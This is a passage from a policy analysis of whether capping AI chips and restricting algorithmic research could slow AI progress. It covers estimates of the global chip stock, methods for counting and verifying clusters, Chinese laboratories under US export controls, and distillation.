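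Anthropic's figures have similar weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues cite its report that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. More relevantly, Anthropic also compared models with human researchers at deciding what to do next in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025, but Anthropic was testing its own model.

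A cut in chips slows research much more when the research is automated. If AI systems did all the research, losing four-fifths of the chips would mean losing four-fifths of the researchers as well as four-fifths of the experiments. Research effort would fall to a fifth in every row of the earlier table, whether or not labour can replace experiments. Greenblatt's figure of 3.5 is lower than 5, which makes sense if researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work, or if people still contribute something that doesn't depend on chips.

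However, the same automation would have made research faster before the cut. If AI systems had tripled the pace of research, slowing it by a factor of 3.5 would only bring it back to about 86% of the pace people had managed without them. If a government waited for automation before cutting compute, a given cut would slow research more, but the government would need a larger cut to bring research down to the same pace.

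A freeze at the existing number of chips is weaker than a cut, because better methods increase the supply of AI researchers. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Whether this becomes a self-sustaining loop depends partly on how much of the research budget goes on running AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues give a formula for the rise in research effort per point of capability, which would have to reach about 15%:

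rise in research effort per point = γ × share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers

The parameter γ measures how much a more capable AI researcher is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Cunningham and colleagues derive a range of 0.15 to 0.3 from older studies. At those values, running AI researchers would have to take up between half and all of the research budget before the loop could sustain itself on a fixed number of chips. The range is uncertain because it combines studies of different tasks and model generations.

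No laboratory has published the share of its research compute that goes to internal coding inference. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its share had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. The current share could be anything from a fraction of a percent to most of the total. Cunningham and colleagues assume it is still low.

OpenAI's experience in August shows how easily a laboratory can move chips from one kind of research to another. On 7 August, after finding preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, the company restricted Astra to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decrease, and these percentages imply that total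 use in these workloads fell by only about 2%. Some researchers also told OpenAI that they had found other uses for chips they could no longer use on Astra. The restriction served its purpose of containing one model, but a government that wanted to slow research as a whole would have to limit the total compute available for it.

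## Counting and monitoring the chips that already exist

To limit the total compute available for research, a government has to know how many chips exist, where they are and what their owners do with them. Enough chips are already installed to support bigger training runs for a year or more after sales stop. Governments could count most of these chips fairly soon, but checking how they are used is much harder.

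### The size of the stock

Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and about 16 million of them were running, according to Epoch AI. The lower figure assumes that new chips take three months to install. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026.

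Sales figures point to a similar total. Voronoi's *Ranked* puts sales in the last quarter of 2025 at about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, two-thirds of them from Nvidia. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, buyers would have added about 33 million in 2026, more than in all previous years combined. Both calculations seem to draw on Epoch AI's database, so they would share any errors in it.

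A freeze on sales at the start of 2026 would have left the world with about 20 million H100-equivalents, and a freeze at the end of the year would leave about 50 million.

The H100-equivalent unit ignores memory and networking, so it also understates how well the newest chips run AI agents. Li finds that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold over the same year. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the same data, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the agent capacity of the older H200 in Epoch AI's model, but it achieved only about half its predicted throughput in a test with one large model. Agents now do part of the research, so the existing chips could supply more research labour than one would expect from their total in H100-equivalents.

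### How analysts count chips

There is no public register of AI chips, so analysts mostly estimate the number from sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* takes Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, divides it among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and divides each amount by an estimated price. If one model brought in $10 billion in a quarter at an estimated $30,000 a chip, the result would be about 333,000 chips. If buyers actually paid $25,000, Nvidia sold 400,000.

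Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals span about a factor of two. The Nvidia estimates are the most reliable, because Nvidia has disclosed total shipments for its last two generations of chips. The estimates for Amazon's own chips are the least reliable, because they depend on indirect evidence and the few large data centres known to use those chips. The database omits smaller designers and still includes chips that have failed.

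Analysts can also estimate the number of chips from a data centre's power supply. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre needs roughly twice as much power as its chips, because servers, networking and cooling use electricity too. A site that draws 140 megawatts could therefore run about 100,000 H100s. OpenAI disclosed that its compute drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.2 million. Even when a company discloses its power use, the number of chips remains uncertain, partly because newer chips do more work per watt.

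In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Satellite images help to find such sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists large buildings, electrical substations, transmission lines and waste heat as the signs.

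These counts are accurate enough to estimate what a freeze would do, but not to rule out a hidden cluster. One percent of 50 million H100-equivalents is 500,000, five times as many chips as Epoch AI's highest estimate for the GPT-4.5 training run.

### Who owns the chips, and where they are

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading laboratories, rent nearly all of their chips, so a government would learn more about their capacity from cloud companies' records than from counting the chips they own.

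The five largest AI developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, a little over a third of those running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Google and Meta also use many chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show, and that cloud companies rent chips to many other customers.

More than 70% of global AI compute is in the United States, and the share is growing, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). One government could therefore reach most of these chips through a few companies. But if 30% of 50 million H100-equivalents are elsewhere, that is still 15 million, nearly as many as the whole world was running a year earlier.

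China's share is harder to estimate. Epoch AI counts chips sold to Chinese companies but leaves out smuggled ones, and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Chinese sites are much smaller than the largest American ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the largest in the world.

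### How long a frozen stock would last

Epoch AI doesn't model how quickly chips fail or become too expensive to run. It says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, that exact figures are "a matter of controversy", and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. Scher and colleagues put the usual life cycle at only a few years.

Without a reliable failure rate, it helps to see how much the rate matters:

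| Chips that fail each year | Share left after five years | Left from 50 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 39 million |
| 10% | 59% | 30 million |
| 20% | 33% | 16 million |

Even in the bottom row, as many H100-equivalents would remain after five years as were running at the end of 2025. Chip failures would barely matter over a delay of a year or two, but would matter a great deal over decades if nobody made replacements.

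Owners are unlikely to retire many chips because of running costs either. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the data centre's overheads, so its electricity costs about 11 cents an hour at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The rental price is $1.50 to $3 an hour in Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI. It could fall by more than 90% and still cover the electricity, though this leaves out staff and repairs. Today an owner may scrap a working chip to free space and power for a better one. Under a freeze no better one would be available, so owners would probably keep old chips for longer.

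### How much larger a training run could get

The number of chips also limits the size of a training run, but the largest runs use only a small part of the stock. GPT-4.5 took at most about 100,000 H100s, by Epoch AI's estimate. If all 50 million H100-equivalents could work together for the same length of time, they could perform at least 500 times as many operations. No one could actually do this, because the chips belong to different owners and sit in hundreds of places with slow connections between them. A more useful comparison is with the chips that each developer was already using in December 2025:

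| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Compared with a cluster of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 17× |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 16× |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 12× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 10× |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 6× |

These multiples are upper limits because they assume that a developer stops all other work and can connect all its chips well enough to train one model.

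They also use an old training run as the baseline, and newer ones have probably been larger. The share of a company's compute that goes to final training runs can be used to estimate how much larger those runs could be, without knowing their current size. If final runs still take about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute, as they did in 2024, the company could make them ten times as large by giving up all other research. It split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, so it could make them twenty times as large if it also stopped serving users. MiniMax's final runs took 23% of its research budget, so giving up other research would allow only about a fourfold increase.

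If training compute grows fivefold a year, as in the earlier examples, it takes a little under a year to grow fourfold, about seventeen months to grow tenfold and about twenty-two months to grow twentyfold. The largest training runs could therefore keep growing at their old pace for roughly one to two years after sales stopped.

A developer would have to run fewer experiments to keep enlarging its training runs, so discoveries would slow before training runs stopped growing. In practice, developers would probably divide the chips between the two, so their largest runs would grow less and they would lose fewer experiments.

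Two other sources of chips would delay the effect further. When a freeze begins, some chips will have left the factory but won't be running yet. At the end of 2025, there were about 4 million H100-equivalents of these, enough to increase the running stock by a quarter. Developers could also rent chips that other companies use for other purposes. If the five largest developers had taken over every running chip in the world at the end of 2025, their compute would have risen 2.6-fold, less than the fourfold growth in OpenAI's compute that year.

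### Whether old chips still matter when new ones outnumber them

Some people think a government needn't look for old chips, because new ones will soon provide nearly all the world's compute. If regulators tracked every chip made from 2027 onwards and total compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, chips made before 2027 would supply 38% of it after one year, 15% after two and 6% after three. New chips are also easier to track. Barnett adds that some existing chips may be in military data centres that governments don't want to open to inspectors.

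This argument holds only if chip production continues. Under a freeze on new supply, no new chips would arrive to outnumber the old ones.

Scher and colleagues argue that unmonitored chips matter even when production continues, because a dangerous training run takes a certain number of chips, regardless of how many others exist. If 1% of the present stock escaped monitoring, that would be 500,000 H100-equivalents, even though their share of the world's compute would shrink every year. In one well-connected cluster, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than three days.

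Each argument is right for a different goal. Small unmonitored clusters hardly matter if the goal is a short delay among the leading developers. But to prevent anyone from training a model above a fixed level of compute, the absolute number of unmonitored chips matters, and each year better methods lower the level of compute that is relevant.

MIRI's draft agreement shows how small the number can be. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The time they need for a training run is:

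time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training job achieves. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, or twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers. The draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so the choice of format changes the time a great deal:

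| Number format | Utilisation | Time for 16 H100s to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 50% | 7 days | 2 years |
| 8-bit | 40% | 9 days | 2.5 years |
| 16-bit | 50% | 15 days | 4 years |
| 16-bit | 40% | 18 days | 5 years |

Scher and colleagues use the top row, which they call realistic but optimistic. All four rows assume the chips run without interruption, so the real times would be longer. An unmonitored cluster of this size could reach the banned level, but few people would wait two to five years for a model that others could have trained in 2024. With 1,000 H100s, the same run would take only 12 days under the top row's assumptions. A search that missed clusters of that size would leave the ban very weak, even if it found 99% of the world's chips.

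### Finding the chips

Governments could begin by requiring owners to report their clusters, and then compare these reports with the sales records of chip designers, server makers and distributors. Inspectors could investigate any discrepancies. Governments could uncover more chips by interviewing people who build and maintain data centres, protecting whistleblowers, and paying people to hand over unwanted chips.

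Physical evidence is strongest for large sites. In this table, the power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per H100, and the times assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation. The last two columns summarise the judgements and schedule of Scher and colleagues:

| H100s in the cluster | Power needed | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How easily others could find it | When it should be registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
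| 100,000 | 140 MW | 3 hours | Easily | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 1.2 days | Probably easily | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 140 kW | 4 months | With difficulty at smaller sizes | Day 100 |
| 16 | 22 kW | 2 years | With great difficulty | Year 2 |

The schedule looks optimistic. It assumes that governments have spent some time looking for clusters before an agreement starts, and no country has tried anything like it. It also gives governments ten days to register 1,000-chip clusters. Scher and colleagues aren't sure that clusters of this size can be found from outside, and the schedule relies mainly on honest reporting and good sales records for them.

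Even so, a government could quickly bring most of its compute under monitoring, because most of it is in large facilities. Epoch AI's 86 sites must average well over 100,000 H100-equivalents each. Sites that large are hard to conceal even if they generate their own power and need no transmission lines. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a global halt, estimates that powering 10,000 chips with diesel generators would take about one tanker of fuel a day.

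Reassuring other countries is harder than finding a company's chips at home. A government can demand records from its own companies and punish them for false reports, but a rival will suspect that the government has hidden some chips itself. Foreign inspectors can confirm what is at a declared site, and satellites can detect large undeclared ones, but neither can rule out a small cluster somewhere in a large country. Scher and colleagues therefore want each state to continue its own intelligence gathering alongside the official inspections.

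### Checking what the chips do

After locating a cluster, inspectors would have to establish what it is doing. In Scher and Thiergart (2024), *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the authors reviewed the available methods and concluded that most needed years of research, but that physical access to data centres could often substitute for missing technology. The main options differ greatly in readiness:

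| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site, then watching them with cameras | That the declared chips are there and stay there | Ready |
| Switching chips off under inspection | That they are doing nothing | Ready |
| Slowing the connections between groups of chips | That the groups can't efficiently train one large model together | Needs small changes to existing equipment |
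| Checking records of what the chips have done | How much chip time is unexplained | Partly ready; repeating sensitive jobs needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Location signals from the chips | Roughly where each chip is, without a visit | Needs better chip security |
| A secure processor attached to each chip | Whether the chip is doing what its owner declared | Needs development and testing |

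Slow connections between groups of chips can make large training runs impractical while still allowing inference, because training moves far more data. Groups of chips training a model together must exchange adjustments for all its parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, that is 200 gigabytes per exchange. Inference only needs to send text to and from users, and a page of text takes a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast internal connections and slow external ones, so that each group can answer users but can't usefully join a larger training run.

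Slow connections between groups of chips are better at enforcing high training limits than low ones. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, one group of 128 H100s would need about 25 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but only three months to reach 10²⁴. Slow connections could therefore be almost enough to enforce a ban on the largest runs, while a limit as low as MIRI's would need smaller groups or additional checks.

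The threshold also determines how complete the records must be. Over 30 days, 100,000 H100s provide 72 million chip-hours. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 28 million, so inspectors could rule it out by confirming what the chips were doing for a little over 60% of that time. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which takes only 280,000 chip-hours, they would have to account for more than 99.6% of the time. They could test the records by repeating a sample of the declared jobs and checking that the results match. But the jobs may contain trade or military secrets, so both sides would need to trust the computers that repeat them.

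On-chip mechanisms would make many visits unnecessary. A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world, since a distant chip takes longer to reply. The chip would sign each answer with a secret key, which has to be secure even against a government that owns the chip. Current chips probably aren't that secure. Scher and Thiergart thought developers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues reported no significant progress on such mechanisms and said the most relevant estimate was two to five more years. Attaching the devices to existing chips could take another one or two years, even if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

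Most of these methods aim to detect training, so they are much less useful for limiting research by AI agents, which is a form of inference. An agent that looks for a better training method uses a chip in much the same way as one that writes software for a customer. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to examine the content of the work, which is more intrusive and may expose customers' private data. Scher and colleagues treated this as a problem for the future, since it wasn't obvious that the AI systems of August 2025 could contribute much to research. A year later, agents were doing part of OpenAI's research.

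A government that wanted to restrict research through chips would therefore find it easier to limit how many chips each laboratory may run than to judge what the chips are used for. Enforcing a limit requires only an accurate count and a way to confirm that the chips above it are off or in use by someone else. Inspectors could begin with the largest sites, using methods that already exist. However, a laboratory could still move the chips it is allowed to run from serving customers to research.

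## Chinese laboratories as a test of progress with scarce chips

No government has capped the total compute of its own leading laboratories, but since 2022 the United States has tried to restrict how much Chinese laboratories can get. Its export controls left many capable Chinese researchers with far fewer chips than their American rivals, though these researchers could still read most published research and, in practice, use American models. Their results are the best available evidence on how far good methods can make up for missing chips. However, Chinese laboratories still got many American chips, and they could follow the lead of American laboratories. Under a limit that applied to everyone, no laboratory would have such a leader to follow.

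### The controls up to late 2026

The first controls, in October 2022, stopped American companies from selling their most advanced AI chips to China. In 2023, Washington tightened the rules so that Chinese companies couldn't order Nvidia's best chips through foreign affiliates. According to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026), many of the Chinese companies then turned to renting chips in overseas data centres, especially in Southeast Asia.

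The US then tightened some controls and loosened others. In December 2024, it banned sales to China of the very fast memory that AI chips need. A month later, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences for advanced chips across much of the world, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the Trump administration issued no replacement until November 2026, and that in the meantime billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips reached data centres that Chinese AI companies used. In January 2026, the US approved sales to China of the H200, a powerful but older Nvidia chip. In May, the Commerce Department confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences too. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) says these subsidiaries may have been able to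 buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months, though officials dispute this.

Renting remained legal until the Commerce Department issued a new rule on 16 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed in American export rules, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That equals about 760 H100s, at about 15,800 units each. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must also identify their users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

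### How Chinese laboratories got chips anyway

80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, projects that American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute at the end of 2027. Renting is the largest channel of access to these chips. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers to train a model. They carried their training data in suitcases full of hard drives because sending it over the internet could have taken months. At the usual eight chips per server, they had rented about 2,400 chips, more than DeepSeek used for the model that made it famous.

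Smuggling is harder to measure. One network smuggled or tried to smuggle at least $160 million worth of chips, which is about 5,000 chips at $30,000 each. According to Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb China's access* (2026), a US indictment describes smugglers using hairdryers to move serial-number labels from real Nvidia servers to dummy machines. Enforcement can work, though. After Malaysia began requiring export permits, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

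Some purchases were legal. In 2026, Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the limits and are normally used for gaming and design. Hampton (2025) notes in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* that companies also stockpiled chips before the controls took effect.

China's own chips are improving, but there are too few of them. 80,000 Hours estimates that the US makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could get Chinese-made memory for only about 16% of its 2026 AI chips. Epoch AI found that Huawei's technology for connecting chips had less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's. Even so, Alibaba's chief executive says the company is training its next Qwen models on its own chips.

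The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones when rented chips are included, according to an Institute for Progress estimate that ChinaTalk cites. If two-thirds of the Chinese total comes from American chips, losing them would widen the gap to about 48 times. Chinese progress is therefore evidence about a much milder shortage than fully enforced controls would have caused.

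### What DeepSeek did with limited chips

DeepSeek, which had only 100 to 150 engineers by one report, released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model based on V3, in January 2025. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. The blogger amistrongeryet judged in *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* that V3 had largely caught up with GPT-4, and that R1 was mostly less capable than OpenAI's o1 but ahead of almost everything else.

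Four methods saved most of the compute:

- V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each word.
- Multi-head latent attention compresses the record that the model keeps of earlier words, so running it takes less memory.
- DeepSeek did much of the training with the faster 8-bit numbers.
- Group relative policy optimisation simplifies reinforcement learning. Developers often train a second model to judge each attempt at a task. DeepSeek instead had the model attempt the same problem several times and compared each attempt with the group's average.

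The widely quoted $6 million training cost is a small part of what DeepSeek spent. The company's technical report put the cost of V3's final training at $5.6 million, based on 2.79 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The report notes that this excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the extra training that produced R1. If final runs took 10% to 23% of DeepSeek's research compute, as they did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the full compute bill was about $25 million to $56 million.

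The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. Nvidia could legally sell them there until the rules tightened in late 2023, so V3 was partly the result of a gap in the first export controls.

DeepSeek was fast to reduce training compute, but not far outside the normal pattern, since followers usually need much less compute than leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and o1 perhaps ten times as much, though it calls the o1 figure speculative. At Scher's median catch-up rate of 16-fold a year, a tenfold reduction takes about ten months. R1 came out eight months after GPT-4o, the model that Epoch AI assumes o1 was built on.

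DeepSeek has stayed close to the frontier since then. According to The Next Web (2026), R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025 on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. In December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 152.0 for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released ten days later. Epoch AI likens a gap of about this size to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026, but by July the strongest Chinese model was probably Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

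### How far behind Chinese models are

A lag in months usually means how long ago the frontier had the follower's current capability. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this from how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier, which is a forecast.

Several organisations have measured the lag. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by its researcher Barry, uses a version limited to cyber skills. The UK AI Security Institute compared models on cyber tasks, according to NDTV. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reports Mozilla's calculation from METR's time horizons. Chris McGuire described a joint American and British government assessment to the Council on Foreign Relations. Some of these compare open-weight models with closed ones,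 which is a reasonable stand-in for the Chinese lag because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general capability, since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general capability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Open-weight and closed models, length of task | 4.4 months |
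| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber tasks | 6–7 months |
| US and UK governments | Kimi K3, cyber tasks | about 6 months |

The UK institute put the cyber lag at six to ten months for most of 2025, so Chinese models may be catching up. But these lags are measured from public release dates, and American companies often keep their best models internal for months before release. For this reason, ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead.

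Other measures make the gap look smaller than it is. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reported a gap of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, based on Arena scores of 1,503 and 1,464. The percentage means little because the Arena scale has an arbitrary zero point. A 39-point lead implies that users would prefer the American model's answers about 56% of the time. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 fell from third on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

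A lag of four to seven months is too short to stop many people from getting dangerous capabilities, since anyone can download an open-weight model. Running one is harder. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 chips. But many companies and governments could still get that hardware.

### How far behind they would be without American work

Part of the capability of Chinese models comes from American ones. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish homegrown capabilities from those derived from the US through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training tasks, espionage and returning researchers. They argue that anyone considering a slowdown should ask what the gap would be if the leader slowed.

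ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis puts China six to seven months behind, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. The second figure relies on an Institute for Progress estimate with three steps:

1. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute.
2. Going by how capability has risen with compute in the past, this advantage alone should put them about 13 months ahead.
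3. Distillation recovers about half of that lead, or 6.5 months, judging by evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1.

Adding the 6.5 months back to the observed lag gives 13 to 14 months.

The growth rates used earlier provide a check on the second step. If compute grows 4.5-fold and methods become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 13.5-fold, and a 16-fold advantage equals about 13 months of growth. If methods become six times as efficient each year, the advantage equals about ten months.

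This calculation assumes that Chinese laboratories lack compute but have methods as good as the American ones, so it already includes what they learn from published papers, former employees of American laboratories and efficiency gains that the leaders have proven. If they lacked those channels too, they would probably be more than 14 months behind. ChinaTalk also says that following the leaders is probably worth somewhat more than 6.5 months. It points out that datasets and reinforcement-learning tasks become much cheaper a few months after the leaders buy them, but it doesn't estimate each channel separately.

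The match between the predicted and observed leads is weaker evidence than it seems, because original Chinese inventions or uncounted chips could also explain why the lead is shorter than 13 months. For example, if the true compute gap were eightfold, compute alone would account for a lead of under ten months, leaving only about three months for distillation to explain.

Chinese companies distil on a large scale. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, cited Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. By September, Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages from five Chinese firms in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

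The benefit of distillation depends on the task and the size of the model. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, the version with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% on a set of difficult science questions and the version with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%, compared with 71.5% for R1. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it.

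Some observers think even this exaggerates the importance of distillation. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, accepts that data from frontier models helps start reasoning training well, but denies that it is the main driver of Chinese progress. Chan told a House committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in Chinese papers.

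ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has tested this. In July 2026, its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff to stop distilling other companies' models, because copying would never let them overtake the leaders. He acknowledged that the decision was causing ByteDance to fall behind. This is only one company's account, but Zhang had little reason to exaggerate the setback.

New defences against distillation may soon provide better evidence. Anthropic says that hiding its models' reasoning and detecting suspicious accounts have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects them to find ways around this. ChinaTalk notes that the code a model writes and its use of software tools remain visible, so Chinese laboratories can still learn from American models in programming, where they seem to have followed those models most closely.

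### Does ingenuity make up for missing chips?

People draw opposite conclusions from this record. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that hardware controls alone will largely fail, because better algorithms and model designs can replace raw computing power. It cites DeepSeek, whose progress it attributes to better memory management and synthetic data. On this view, limiting the supply of chips mainly leads researchers to find ways to use fewer of them.

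AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says Chinese laboratories lead the world in research on efficiency, which is where a chip shortage would be expected to direct their effort. This is some evidence for economists' prediction that researchers would adapt to a lasting limit on compute.

But efficient methods also help laboratories that have plenty of chips. DeepSeek published its methods, so American laboratories can use them with 16 times the compute. Epoch AI also points out that large companies developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, although these inventions may not have required that much compute. Chinese researchers have sometimes had the right idea but too few chips to exploit it. Hampton describes a laboratory that was developing techniques similar to those in Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but could make only clips of a few seconds.

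The opposing view is that Chinese laboratories do well because richer laboratories make the expensive discoveries first. A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, with little public information about its design. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of o1. If a limit applied to everyone, no laboratory could wait for a richer one to show what works, and none would have a stronger model to distil. A general limit would then slow progress more than the Chinese lag suggests.

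The second reading fits the evidence better, but the evidence doesn't show how much more a general limit would slow progress. Borrowing also goes in both directions. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that American developers build products on Chinese open-weight models. Under a general limit, researchers everywhere would work on saving compute and could share what they found.

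A more basic problem with using the lag to predict the effect of a freeze is that the controls reduced Chinese laboratories' compute but didn't stop it from growing. Epoch AI thinks the overall compute gap has probably changed little over time. In the growth models, a laboratory that always has a sixteenth of the leader's compute improves as fast as the leader and stays a constant distance behind, which is roughly what Chinese laboratories have done. Their steady progress is therefore weak evidence that progress would continue if compute stopped growing.

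The November rule may come closer to testing this. Bob Chen, a Shanghai venture capitalist, told AFP in a report published by The Korea Times that the new restrictions and the defences against distillation amount to a "total lockdown" in the short term. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that the lag could grow to nine months. If Chinese compute stopped growing while American compute kept rising 4.5-fold a year, the earlier calculation implies that the lag would grow by about seven months a year, even if both sides had equally good methods. A much smaller increase would support the view that ingenuity can replace chips. But American companies are restricting distillation at the same time, so a larger increase wouldn't show which restriction had caused it.

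## Whether restrictions on algorithmic research could be monitored

Limiting chips slows the search for better AI methods but doesn't end it, and methods spread easily, which is partly why Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the leaders. A government that also restricted research could probably monitor large, known laboratories closely enough to stop most of their work on better methods. It would struggle to find a small secret project, and such projects will become harder to find as AI systems do more of the research.

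### Why research is harder to see than chips

A new training method may be only a few lines of code, so it is easy to copy and leaves far less trace than a chip. It can also have harmless uses. An optimiser that makes a frontier model cheaper to train may also reduce the cost of training a model that reads X-rays. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Barnett and Scher, suggests that securing such methods has probably received less attention than securing the parameters of finished models.

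Many experiments are also too small to notice. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Barnett's finding that about half of the innovations in his catalogue required fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Eight H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

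Research at the frontier is easier to see, because developers need larger clusters to test ideas at scale. It also depends on a fairly small number of people. Scher and colleagues estimated the size of several groups for their draft agreement:

| Group | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| People whom the head of an Amazon AI laboratory would trust to build a frontier model with a very large computing budget | fewer than 150 |
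| Technical staff at the leading AI companies | about 5,000 |
| People who attend the main AI conferences | about 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | about 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | millions to tens of millions |

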